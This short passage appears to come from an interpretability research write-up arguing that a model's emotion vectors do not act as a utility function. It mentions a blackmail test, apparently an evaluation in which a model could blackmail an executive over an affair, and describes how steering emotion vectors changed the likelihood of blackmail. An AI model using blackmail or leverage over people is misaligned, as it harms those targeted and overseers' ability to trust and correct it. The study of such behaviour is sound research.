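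The results don't fit the idea that the emotion vectors are a utility function, with pleasant emotions marking the outcomes the model wants. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less likely, and valence was only weakly related to preference in the report on Mythos Preview. An emotion vector also doesn't stand for an outcome. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector rose sharply while the model was reading an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. At that point the vector represented the executive's desperation, not something the model was trying to bring about.
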